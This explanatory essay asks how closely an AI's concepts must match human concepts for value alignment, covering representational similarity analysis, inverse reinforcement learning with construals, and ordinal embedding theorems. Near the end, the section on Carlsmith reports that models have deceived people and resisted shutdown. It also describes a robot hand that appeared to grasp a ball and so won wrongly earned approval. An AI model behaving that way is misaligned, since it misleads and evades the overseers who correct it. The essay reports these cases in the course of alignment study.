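# How closely an AI's concepts must match human concepts for its values to be aligned

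## Concepts as spaces, and how two spaces are compared

Value alignment is the aim of building AI systems that act according to human values, but definitions vary. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) quote one definition in which aligned systems follow "our ethical principles and objectives" and another in which aligned AI does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. They complain that even the people who offer such definitions don't make their meaning clear.

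On either definition, a system needs more than a list of values, because it must also recognise what those values are about. A system told to avoid cruelty will avoid whatever it classifies as cruel. If it classifies cases differently from us, it will also act differently, however faithfully it follows the instruction. Psychology, neuroscience, decision theory and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) all bear on how closely its classifications must match ours. We can ask this question more precisely if we treat a concept as a space, with cases as points and differences between cases as distances.

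### Concepts in models and in people

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A list of 2,048 numbers fixes a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so every sentence has a location in the model's representation space. A model concept is whatever inside the system functions as a concept, and researchers most often look for it as a direction in that space. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 models, using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find the direction for care, they averaged the activations from scenarios about care, subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, and scaled the result to length one, which gives a vector **v**. For a new text with activations **h**,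 the score **v** · **h** measures how far the text lies along that direction.

A concept in a model may be a direction, a region or a curved surface. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) describes two neurons that respond to the orientation of an edge, with response curves a quarter of a cycle apart. As the edge turns, their joint response moves around a circle, which no single direction can capture. The paper is about the brain, but the same geometry applies to artificial networks.

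A human concept is the way people sort, rank and compare cases of a kind. Nobody can inspect it directly. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) says that cognitive science usually treats people as black boxes and infers their representations from behaviour. Participants rate how alike two things are, pick the odd one out of three, or sort a collection into groups. Multidimensional scaling can then place the items in a space so that the ones people call similar lie close together.

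Brain recordings are another way to measure human concepts. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (2023) compares people's similarity judgments about objects with two kinds of recording: functional MRI, which uses blood flow to locate brain activity, and magnetoencephalography, which uses magnetic fields to time it. The judgments corresponded most strongly with activity in areas towards the back and underside of the brain, and the correspondence began 80 to 100 milliseconds after an object appeared. So the two methods, judgments and recordings, agree to some extent, at least for objects. Both are still indirect, so a model can only be compared with some measurement of a person's concepts.

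### Distances between cases, and between concepts

A metric space is a set of points with a distance *d* that obeys three rules. The distance between *x* and *y* is zero when they are the same point and positive otherwise. It is the same in both directions, so *d*(*x*, *y*) = *d*(*y*, *x*). Going from *x* to *z* through *y* is never shorter than going directly, so *d*(*x*, *z*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) + *d*(*y*, *z*), which is called the triangle inequality.

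Cruelty can be treated as a metric space whose points are the cases to which the concept might apply (a jeer, a slap, a whipping). The distance between two cases is how much they differ in a person's judgement or in a model's activations. For a model, this is often the straight-line distance between two lists of activations. For people, a metric space is an idealisation. Someone may say that a jeer is rather like a slap but hesitate to say that a slap is like a jeer, which violates the requirement that distance be the same in both directions. Partly for such reasons, the literature tends to use the term "dissimilarity", which Kriegeskorte and Wei use more broadly to include measures that may not be distances in the strict sense.

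We can now compare a person's concepts with a model's in two ways, which are easy to confuse. The first compares the structure inside a concept, such as whether the person and the model agree on degrees of cruelty, so that both put a whipping further from a jeer than a slap is. The second compares the concept's place among its neighbours, such as how near cruelty lies to neglect and to punishment. Agreement on one doesn't guarantee agreement on the other. A model might grade acts of cruelty exactly as people do but put punishment so close to cruelty that it objects to a parking fine. Another might separate the three concepts properly but rank a jeer as crueller than a whipping.

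Yu and colleagues made both sorts of measurement. They scored Reddit posts along the direction for a single foundation and checked whether posts that human annotators had labelled with that foundation scored higher than the rest. They then repeated this for every combination of label and direction, which gave a matrix of relations between foundations. The first measurement reveals only a little about the structure within a concept, because it compares posts that carry a label with posts that lack it. It can show that the direction separates the two groups, but not that the model grades the cases within each group as people would.

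*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares concepts only with one another, and describes this as a shift from asking where a concept is to asking how several concepts relate. Reblitz-Richardson trained six simple classifiers on small open models, one for each of the five foundations above and one for liberty, and measured the cosines between the directions they learned. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. The average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the moral directions are somewhat similar but still distinct.

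Moral Foundations Theory also predicts two groups, with care, fairness and liberty in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. The study found no sign of these groups, but its test could not have produced a *p*-value below 0.10, because six concepts can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. Either way, these angles don't show whether a model rates whipping as worse than jeering.

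### A comparison worked by hand

The standard way of comparing two such spaces is representational similarity analysis (RSA). It starts from a dissimilarity matrix, a table of how different each pair of cases is. For example, suppose people compare four acts: whipping a dog, leaving a dog unfed, sending a child to its room, and forgetting to collect a child from school. They rate each pair from 0 (no difference) to 10, and the table below shows their average ratings above the diagonal.

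Suppose also that the model has only two units, and that the acts produce the activations (6, 4), (6, 1), (2, 4) and (2, 1), in that order. The distance between the whipping and the forgotten child is √((6 − 2)² + (4 − 1)²) = 5. The other distances, calculated the same way, are below the diagonal. All the figures are invented.

| | Whipping | Unfed dog | Sent to room | Forgotten child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
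| **Whipping** | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| **Unfed dog** | 3 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| **Sent to room** | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **Forgotten child** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Four acts make six pairs (in general, *n* cases make *n*(*n* − 1)/2). Read along the rows, the people's figures for these pairs are 2, 6, 9, 8, 7 and 4, with a mean of 6. The model's are 3, 4, 5, 5, 4 and 3, with a mean of 4. Subtracting the means gives −4, 0, 3, 2, 1 and −2 for the people and −1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and −1 for the model. The products of matching entries in these new lists add up to 4 + 0 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 11. The squares of the entries add up to 34 for the people and 4 for the model. The correlation is 11/√(34 × 4), or about 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

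The method requires the model and the people to consider the same four acts, with the rows of the two tables in the same order. It doesn't require matching units in the model to neurons in the brain or to thoughts. In the example, the only data from the people are their ratings.

Changes to the model's wiring don't affect the result if they preserve the distances. Swapping the two units, for example, keeps every distance the same. So does a rotation, such as one that makes the first unit's new value 0.8 times the old first value minus 0.6 times the old second, and the second unit's new value 0.6 times the old first plus 0.8 times the old second. The whipping moves to (2.4, 6.8) and the unfed dog to (4.2, 4.4), so every individual value has changed, but the two points are still exactly 3 apart. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such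 measures, lists the changes that preserve straight-line distances: reordering the units, rotating or reflecting the whole arrangement, and shifting it. Enlarging everything by the same factor multiplies each distance by that factor, which doesn't change a correlation.

Stretching a single axis, however, can change the result. If only the second unit's readings are doubled, the model's distances become 6, 4, 7.2, 7.2, 4 and 6. Their correlation with the people's ratings drops from 0.94 to 0.21, although the model has lost no information about the four acts. Klabunde and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether such a change should count. Some say it should not, because the next layer of the network could undo the stretch and leave the output unchanged. Critics reply that training is sensitive to stretching. They add that once a network has more units than there are cases,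 a measure that ignores every reversible linear change can treat very different representations as equivalent. Even this simple procedure therefore requires a decision about how much structure matters.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of comparing relations between things instead of the things themselves goes back at least to the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who in 1970 called it second-order isomorphism. They argued that the similarities among mental representations should resemble the similarities among the things represented. The mind's representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more similar to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon.

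The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that concepts are positions in a neural network's activation space, and that two concepts are alike when their positions are. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that this only lets us compare concepts within a single space. They argued that before we can say two people's concepts have similar positions, we must know that the dimensions of their spaces stand for the same properties. But whether two dimensions stand for the same property is itself a question about when two meanings are the same, which Churchland's proposal was meant to avoid.

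In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), which they extended in a journal article in 2000, Laakso and Cottrell replied that two spaces can be compared without matching their dimensions, by correlating the distances between points, as in the example above. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Different networks received different numerical codes for the light, which they likened to the senses of different species. When networks shared a code but had different random starting weights, the distances in their hidden layers correlated above 0.87. Across three of the codes, the correlation was still above 0.8. In a second experiment, using networks with 3 to 10 hidden units, the average correlation was about 0.93.

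The result has limits. In that second experiment, networks trained on two very different codes correlated at only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training. All the networks also learned the same five labels, so the training itself taught them to divide the colours in the same places.

Fodor and Lepore (1999) objected in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that the method compares neural spaces, whose dimensions are the firing of particular cells, while Churchland needed to compare semantic spaces, whose dimensions are properties such as hardness. They imagine two people who place rocks identically on hardness, colour and weight, one of whom also believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. The shared part of their spaces matches perfectly, but it seems odd to say that they have the same concept of a rock. Calvo Garzón, in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral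 Information Challenge*, raises a related objection about differences in what people happen to have learned, and argues that the colour simulations cannot resolve it.

Part of this objection can be treated as practical advice. Adding turtles, people and statues to the list of cases and asking how alike they are will probably reveal the odd belief about rocks as a distance that is too short. The choice of cases determines what a comparison can detect, and so does the question put to participants, because similarity, as Fodor and Lepore insist, is always similarity in some respect. Even if the comparison follows this advice, two spaces could agree on every distance and still be about different things. This is one of several facts that a high RSA score can conceal.

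Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) introduced RSA in its present form in *Representational similarity analysis*. They wanted to test computer models of vision against brain scans, but could not tell which unit of a model corresponded to which patch of a scan. Dissimilarity matrices let them compare the two without that matching. The same method works across species. The review *Representational maps in the brain* (2024) describes how Kriegeskorte and coworkers showed people and monkeys pictures of animate and inanimate objects, and compared human brain scans with recordings from single cells in monkeys.

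Many rival measures have followed, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* argues that the field still lacks an agreed account of what it means for two neural systems to be alike. One reason is that a definition of likeness can require more or less shared structure. For example, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, distinguish the distances in a representation from its topology, which is roughly which points lie next to which. Adding ranking to their distinction gives three grades of match. An order match holds when both systems rank the cases, or the distances between cases, in the same way. A topological match holds when neighbours in one system are neighbours in the other, even if the distances between them differ. A metric match holds when the distances themselves agree, up to the choice of a unit.

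## Why shared values may need shared concepts

An order, topological or metric match between an AI's concepts and ours matters only if a mismatch would do harm. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that it would. Their argument starts from how people plan. People don't think about a street or a tax return in full detail. They form a simplified picture that leaves out some features, because it takes less effort to use. Rane and colleagues call this picture a construal, a term from earlier work by Ho and colleagues.

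People decide what to do, and what to care about, in terms of the features in their construal, which is how they see the situation. Someone who hasn't noticed a bike lane can't prefer to keep out of it. Because people's actions depend on both their construal and what they want, an observer who is wrong about the first can easily be wrong about the second. For example, an observer who assumes that a pedestrian standing in the bike lane knows it is there would naturally conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle. The paper therefore concludes that a system must get our concepts right before it can share our values.

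People can also share a value but disagree about what it requires. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues mention young children who think that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after seeing the same amount of liquid poured into each. A child and an adult might both want to share juice fairly but disagree about who got more.

### Inferring what someone wants

The 2023 paper makes the argument precise using inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards for what it does and learns to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse version, the system watches someone act and works out which rewards would explain the behaviour. This is more useful than simple imitation because rewards carry over to new situations. For example, someone who avoids spinach at home will probably avoid it in a restaurant. The method also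 works on a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

The mathematics describes the world as a set of states, such as the places where a person might stand, and a set of actions, such as a step north. A transition function *T* gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another. A reward function *R* gives the reward for each action in each state. The observer sees a path ζ, which is a sequence of states and actions, and applies Bayes' rule:

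*P*(*R* | ζ) = *P*(ζ | *R*) · *P*(*R*) / *P*(ζ)

Here *P*(*R*) is how plausible the observer found those rewards beforehand, and *P*(ζ | *R*) is how likely someone with those rewards would be to take that path. *P*(ζ) is the overall probability of the path, and dividing by it makes the probabilities of all the candidate rewards add up to one.

To calculate *P*(ζ | *R*), the observer needs a theory of how people plan. The usual theory is that they plan well, if not perfectly, and that they know the true *T*. Rane and colleagues drop the assumption about *T*. They let the person plan with a construed transition function *T*′, and infer it together with the rewards:

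*P*(*R*, *T*′ | ζ) = *P*(ζ | *R*, *T*′) · *P*(*R*, *T*′) / *P*(ζ)

### The bakery in the courtyard

Suppose Alice wants a coffee. She prefers a family bakery to a fast-food franchise, and will walk any distance to the bakery if she thinks she can get in. But the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way to reach it is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't realise this, so she goes to the franchise. An observer who assumes she knows the way in will conclude that she prefers fast food.

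A calculation with invented numbers shows how joint inference can avoid the mistake. Suppose the observer watches Alice in three districts. In one, the bakery is on an open street, and she goes there. In the other two, it is in a courtyard, and she goes to the franchise. Suppose also that she goes to the place she prefers, given her picture of the city, 90 percent of the time, and to the other place 10 percent of the time.

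If Alice prefers the bakery and doesn't know about the unlocked doors, the probability of what the observer saw is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. If she prefers the bakery and knows about the doors, it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. If she prefers the franchise, the doors make no difference, and the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081.

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the doors compares only 0.009 for the bakery with 0.081 for the franchise, and becomes 90 percent sure that she prefers the franchise. An observer who starts by treating all four combinations of preference and knowledge as equally likely adds 0.729, 0.009, 0.081 and 0.081 to get 0.9. The two bakery combinations contribute 0.738 to that total, so this observer is 82 percent sure that she prefers the bakery.

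The second observer's inference depends mostly on the visit to the open bakery. Given only the two courtyard districts, the second observer would put the chance that Alice prefers the bakery at about 34 percent, which is less wrong than the first observer's estimate but still wrong. Joint inference needs at least one occasion on which ignorance and dislike would lead to different behaviour.

### How large the error can be

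To put a limit on the damage, Rane and colleagues borrow a theorem from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, who studied learners whose teacher works in a different environment from their own. Imagine that two systems learn from Alice and then act in the real city. One allows for her construal and the other assumes that she plans with the true *T*. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the total rewards that they collect, by Alice's real standards. Then

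|*V*₁ − *V*₂| ≤ γ · *R*max / (1 − γ)² · *d*

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. *R*max is the size of the largest possible single reward. The mismatch *d* measures how far apart *T* and *T*′ are. For each state and action, the absolute differences between the probabilities under *T* and *T*′ are summed over all possible next states, and *d* is the largest of these sums. It is 0 if *T* and *T*′ agree everywhere, and 2 if, for some state and action, no next state is possible under both.

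A single door is enough to make *d* equal to 2, because Alice thinks that pushing it would leave her in the street when it would actually let her in. If γ is 0.9 and *R*max is 1, the limit is 0.9 × 1 / 0.01 × 2 = 180. But any system's total reward must then be between −10 and 10, so two systems can differ by at most 20. The limit is therefore uninformative for the bakery. At this discount rate, it is informative only when *d* is below about 0.22. It also depends only on the largest disagreement, so it is the same for one misjudged door as for a thousand.

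Viano and colleagues call their limit tight, meaning the gap can reach it in some cases. Rane and colleagues infer that the risk grows quickly with the mismatch. This is a fair warning, but an upper limit describes the worst case rather than the typical one.

Skalse and Abate (2024) provide better support in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, which finds that very mild errors in the assumed link between rewards and behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards. They count two reward functions as the same if both rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, so these errors are more than differences of scale. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that none of the three most common models of behaviour is robust to even slight mistakes about the transition function.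 These are also worst-case results, but they mean we can't assume that a small misreading of someone's construal will cause only a small misreading of their values.

### The maze experiment

Rane and colleagues also tested the idea in simple grid mazes based on the city. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal and blue blocks for buildings. Some squares in the blocks were lighter blue "notches" that a walker could pass through. A simulated walker either used the notches or treated every block as solid, and preferred either pink or yellow, which made four scenarios. In each scenario the walker crossed three mazes. The hard scenario was the one in which the walker preferred pink but ignored the notches, because it could then reach the pink goal in only one of the three mazes.

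The researchers gave the paths to two programs, one that inferred only rewards and one that inferred rewards and construal together. In the hard scenario, the joint program correctly inferred that the walker preferred pink, while the reward-only program inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow. When the walker did use the notches, the two programs performed about equally well.

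One hundred people then watched replays of the same paths and said whether each walker preferred pink and whether the walker had realised that the notches were passable. In the hard scenario 70 percent got the preference right, and in the other three 98 or 99 percent did. So people can take account of what someone else has failed to notice. But the instructions had told them that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches and so might think a goal was out of reach. The result doesn't show how often people would think of this unprompted.

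The people's judgments about preferences correlated at 0.970 with the joint program's and at 0.757 with the reward-only program's. Each correlation is based on only four points, one per scenario. With four points, a correlation's *p*-value is one minus its absolute value, so the *p*-values here are about 0.03 and 0.24. Four points are too few to establish that the joint program matches people better, and most of the difference comes from the hard scenario.

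The study also can't show which grade of match is needed. A walker who ignores the notches misses the distinction between squares that block the way and squares that don't. The mazes don't test what happens when two minds draw the same distinctions but rank cases differently or place them at different distances. Wynn and colleagues have since studied more directly how a closer match affects the learning of values.

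It is also debatable whether Alice's problem is about concepts. She knows what an unlocked door is, but doesn't know that this one is unlocked. Most of the paper's real-world examples are similar: a driver who doesn't see a car in the blind spot, a surgeon who doesn't realise that a tool is still inside the patient, people who don't apply for financial support because they haven't heard of it. In these cases the observer needs to know what people believe, and can describe their beliefs in concepts that everyone shares.

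### Modelling a person's concepts

In the maze study, the successful program keeps its own, more accurate map and adds a model of the walker's map, rather than adopting the walker's concepts. Recent work has mostly followed this approach. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) infers desires, beliefs and goals from the routes of simulated agents, including which of 24 places an agent believes to be available. That is close to Alice's problem, but the places and the six kinds of activity an agent may desire are fixed in advance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates language models' preferences together with the flaws in their decision-making. This generally predicted new choices better than assuming that the models acted perfectly on the intended preferences.

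Such methods can recover only so much from behaviour alone. Rawat and Rust point out that many different reward functions can explain the same choices, and that treating beliefs as unknown adds further possibilities. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that looking for the simplest combination of rewards and planning habits doesn't solve this in general. The paper's remedy is to collect some behaviour on tasks where the rewards are already known. For Alice, that might mean watching how she gets around when her destination is already known.

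*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the idea to the ratings people give AI systems during training. In an early experiment, evaluators watched a video of a robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Their approval then encouraged the wrong behaviour. A system that correctly modelled the evaluators' beliefs could have treated their approval as approval of grasping.

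Lang and Forré assume that people value behaviour by adding up its features, each with its own weight. Suppose an evaluator gives working code a weight of 5 and a security hole a weight of −8 (the numbers are invented). If she overlooks a hole in a working program, she will rate it 5, although by her own standards it is worth −3. A system that assumes she saw the hole will infer that she doesn't mind holes. A system that accounts for her missing it will infer nothing about holes from that rating. If she then notices a hole in another working program, she will rate that program −3, and subtracting 5 for the working code gives the correct weight of −8.

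Nobody has a complete list of the features that a person cares about, but Lang and Forré prove that a system can use its own features instead if a linear map converts them into the person's features, both as they really are and as the person believes them to be. If the person's ratings then leave no ambiguity, the system can work out exactly what the person values.

Unlike the mazes, this bears on how closely the concepts must match. A linear map can stretch some axes, shrink others and merge several of the system's features into one. So on these assumptions, a system can learn someone's values without a metric match, or even a one-to-one match, as long as its features contain every distinction the person makes. Lang and Forré haven't yet tested this on real evaluators.

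### Giving an AI concepts like ours

Kaj Sotala had earlier made the bolder proposal that AI systems should have concepts like ours, and not just models of our concepts. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises his 2015 workshop paper on the idea. He argued that programmers can't explicitly define well-being or rights, but that the brain may form its concepts by a fairly small set of rules, and an AI that used similar rules might learn similar concepts. The summary also lists obstacles, including the influence of the human body on thought and the social nature of many concepts.

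Kaj Sotala's series of posts *Concept Safety* (2015) discusses how to make an AI's concepts similar to human ones and how to check the result. Some of the evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent words as points in a space. The step from "man" to "woman" also leads roughly from "king" to "queen", although nobody designed it to. Sotala admits that this proves little, because the systems learn from human language and might be expected to pick up human relationships.

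Sotala proposed a stricter test based on neuroscience. Shinkareva and colleagues had trained a classifier on the brain activity of people reading words for tools and dwellings. For 8 out of 12 participants, the classifier could then identify which of the two categories a drawing they were looking at belonged to, without having been trained on any data from that person. Sotala suggested trying the same kind of transfer between a person and an AI. If the two spaces had similar shapes, the brain activity for "cat" could be used to find the AI's representation of a cat. Developers could even train an AI so that a classifier built on brain data could identify its concepts.

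These suggestions require different degrees of matching. Lining up two shapes requires distances to agree at least roughly, while a classifier only requires the categories to be separate. The post doesn't endorse one over the other.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) ties values to concepts even more closely. It defines a human value as a concept that groups together situations in which someone has received rewards, and that has come to carry a good or bad feeling of its own. The feeling can spread to related concepts. Someone who is afraid of snakes may start to avoid zoos, and then situations where a friend might suggest going to one. If this is right, a person's values depend partly on which of their concepts are close to each other, which is a reason to care about topology.

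Sotala also uses the account to explain how values adapt. American law once gave landowners control of all the air above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 1946. A system that had recorded only a preference for unlimited ownership could not judge whether the new rule respected what people cared about, because it would not know why they cared about owning land.

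*AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces a grant summary that says, without qualification, that an AI must understand human values to respect them and that this "requires having similar concepts as humans do".

### Would good behaviour be enough?

One might reply that we rarely inspect each other's concepts, and that if an AI behaves well, it doesn't matter how it represents what it is doing. Joe Carlsmith develops a version of this view in an essay on whether AI systems with alien motives can be safe. Image classifiers, for example, can be fooled by tiny alterations that wouldn't fool a person, so they recognise cats in a partly non-human way, but they are still reliable enough for many uses.

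Carlsmith then imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If the differences never matter in practice, this AI may be as safe as an honest one. People's concepts of honesty also differ a little, and we still trust each other. Even *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), which argues that a shared way of representing situations must come before shared values, accepts that current training methods work where one already exists tacitly.

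Good behaviour in some cases is compatible with many different concepts. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues mention a classifier that had learned to apply the word "wolf" to snow in the background of a picture. It would pass any test in which the wolves stood in snow and the other animals didn't. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the problem more generally. An agent's behaviour may fit several models of the world, and these can lead to different actions in a new situation, so an observer may only be able to narrow down what the agent will do.

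Carlsmith accepts that non-human concepts make an AI harder to predict, but replies that odd behaviour in some cases need not mean catastrophic behaviour in the cases that matter. That seems right, and it counts against requiring a perfect match. But it leaves open which mismatches are harmless. Finding out where schmonesty and honesty differ would require comparing the concepts, or at least testing many more cases. If an AI modelled the world without human concepts at all, it would be hard even to know which cases to test.

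### Understanding a value without holding it

An AI might also understand cruelty exactly as we do and have nothing against it. Discussions of AI safety often describe such an AI as a genie that knows what you want but doesn't care. The maze experiment can't address this problem, because in inverse reinforcement learning the inferred rewards normally go to a system that people built to pursue them.

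In a comment under the 2015 post, Sotala answered the worry that an AI might not care about the right things by describing such an AI as one that people have failed to teach. Giving an AI concepts similar to ours is part of a strategy for teaching it, because its goals can then refer to the same things as ours. Sotala called this "hacking at the edges" and not a complete solution.

Carlsmith gives a reason to think that an AI may be more likely to care about something it understands. Language models learn concepts such as helpfulness and honesty from a vast amount of human writing before they receive most of the training that shapes their conduct, so that later training can build motives out of those concepts. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't make our ancestors care directly about inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of their genes they and their relatives pass on), because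 no human had that concept until recently.

The evidence so far is mixed. Carlsmith notes that fairly basic training methods have produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. But models have also deceived people and resisted being shut down, and Carlsmith thinks their reasons were mostly ones people can recognise, such as finishing a task. If so, human-like concepts seem to shape the models' motives but haven't been enough to make those motives good.

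If, as Sotala suggests, a human value is a concept together with a feeling, a system could acquire the concept without anything that functions like the feeling. It might then rank a whipping as crueller than a slap, as we do, yet be equally willing to carry out either.

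## Matching order

An order match can be a shared ranking of cases, such as a whipping being crueler than a slap, or a shared ranking of the distances between cases, such as a slap being closer to a shove than to a whipping. An AI and a human who rank cases the same way can still disagree widely about which ones to call cruel. If they also rank the distances the same way, this can, under the right conditions, amount to a metric match.

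### Ranking cases

Suppose Ann and Ben score five acts for cruelty from 0 to 10, and both call an act cruel if it scores more than 5.

| Act | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Jeer | 1 | 1 |
| Shove | 3 | 2 |
| Slap | 4 | 6 |
| Beating | 8 | 7 |
| Whipping | 9 | 9 |

Ann and Ben rank the acts identically, so their Spearman's rank correlation is 1. This is the usual measure of such agreement, and it replaces each score with its rank and then correlates the ranks. But Ben calls the slap cruel and Ann doesn't. Ben could lower his cut-off to 1.5 and call the shove cruel too, without changing his ranking. Two people who rank the acts identically could even disagree about all five, if one put the cut-off below the jeer and the other put it above the whipping.

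Two people rank cases identically when a strictly increasing function turns one person's scores into the other's. Such a function can stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another, so two people who share a ranking may still use different cut-offs. They may also disagree about how much crueller one act is than another, which matters when a choice involves risks or trade-offs.

A shared ranking still limits the disagreement. If Ben's cut-off is lower than Ann's, he calls every act cruel that she calls cruel, and the acts they disagree about sit next to each other in the ranking. A system that has learned someone's ranking therefore only has to find the cut-off. It can ask whether the middle act is cruel, then repeat the question for the middle of the half that must contain the cut-off, until it finds it. If the person answers consistently, this takes at most three questions for five acts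 and ten for a thousand.

### Ranking distances

Ann's scores put the slap closer to the shove (a difference of 1) than to the beating (a difference of 4), while Ben's put it closer to the beating. So Ann and Ben rank the acts in the same order but rank the distances between them differently.

Two people can also agree perfectly on the distances between acts but rank the acts in opposite orders. Suppose Carol gives each act 10 minus Ann's score. The distance between any two acts is the same for both women, but Carol considers the jeer the cruellest act and the whipping the mildest.

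Even so, the order of the distances between acts is much harder to match by chance than the order of the acts themselves. There are 120 ways to rank five acts. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank the ten distances between them, although points on a line can't produce all of these rankings.

Researchers collect these rankings by asking people either to compare two separate pairs or to answer a triplet question, such as whether a slap is more like a shove or a whipping. Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, argue that triplets are easier for people. It is easier to say whether red is more like purple or green than whether red and green are more alike than a cow and a fish. Both kinds of question avoid a problem with rating scales, where one person's 2 may be another person's 4.

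### How a ranking can fix distances

Shepard's *The Analysis of Proximities* (1962) described a computer program that reconstructed the positions of points from one number for each pair. That number was an unknown monotonic function of the distance between the two points, which preserves the ranking of the distances and little else.

The ranking of distances between cases can be enough to fix their relative positions. Suppose that cases fill a line from 0 to 1 without gaps. The case at 0.5 is equally far from both ends, while any case to its left is closer to 0 and any case to its right is closer to 1. Another arrangement with the same ranking must therefore put the counterpart of 0.5 exactly halfway between the counterparts of 0 and 1. The same reasoning fixes the cases at 0.25 and 0.75, then the eighths, and so on. Once we choose where the two ends go, every other case has only one possible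 position.

A similar result holds in more dimensions. Let φ move each case *x* to a new position φ(*x*) in a space with the same number of dimensions, and suppose that for all cases *x*, *y* and *z*

‖*x* − *y*‖ < ‖*x* − *z*‖ exactly when ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*y*)‖ < ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*z*)‖

Here ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the straight-line distance between *x* and *y*, so the condition says that every triplet question has the same answer before and after the move. If the cases fill an open region of the space, then

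φ(*x*) = λ*R*(*x*) + *b*

where λ is a positive number, *R* is a rotation or reflection, and *b* is a shift. Every distance is multiplied by the same λ. The two arrangements therefore match in metric, up to the choice of a unit.

Shepard argued for a version of this in 1966, and *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding* (Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane, 2023) explains his argument. If φ preserves the ranking, it also keeps equal distances equal, so it turns every sphere into another sphere. The only maps that do this are the kind above and those that involve an inversion, which turns a sphere inside out. An inversion would scramble the ranking of spheres that share a centre, so only the first kind remains. Shepard implicitly assumed that the new positions also fill the whole space.

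Real data consist of finitely many cases, and for these the result remained a conjecture for about fifty years. *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* (Kleindessner and Luxburg, 2014) proved that a complete ranking of the distances among a large finite set of points determines their positions approximately, up to scale, rotation, reflection and shift. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) simplified the proof and showed that triplet comparisons are enough.

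Arias-Castro first shows that φ makes no sudden jumps. Cases at equal distances from *x* must then stay at equal distances from φ(*x*), because otherwise a tiny movement of one of them would change an answer. So midpoints remain midpoints, as they did on the line, and φ therefore keeps straight lines straight and evenly spaced. φ must also stretch all directions by the same amount, because stretching one direction more than another would make some equal distances unequal.

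Many comparisons of AI models use the angle between two lists of activations instead of the straight-line distance. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (Coda and Arias-Castro, 2026) proves a similar result for cosines, treating the cases as points on a sphere. In three or more dimensions, the cases need to fill only a patch of the sphere, but on a circle they must fill slightly more than half. If they filled exactly half, each case's angle from one end of the half circle could be halved without changing the order of any two similarities.

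### Where the theorems apply

These theorems need the number of dimensions to be fixed and small compared with the number of cases. *Fast Stochastic Ordinal Embedding with Variance Reduction and Adaptive Step Size* (2019) cites the known result that *n* points can realise any ranking of their distances in *n* − 2 dimensions, so 128 cases can realise any ranking in 126 dimensions. Even on a flat page, the ranking of distances between three acts doesn't determine their shape. Distances of 3, 4 and 5 make a right-angled triangle, while distances of 3, 3.1 and 6 have the same ranking but make nearly a straight line. A language model's activations may have thousands of dimensions, so the theorems are useful only if the cases vary along a few of them.

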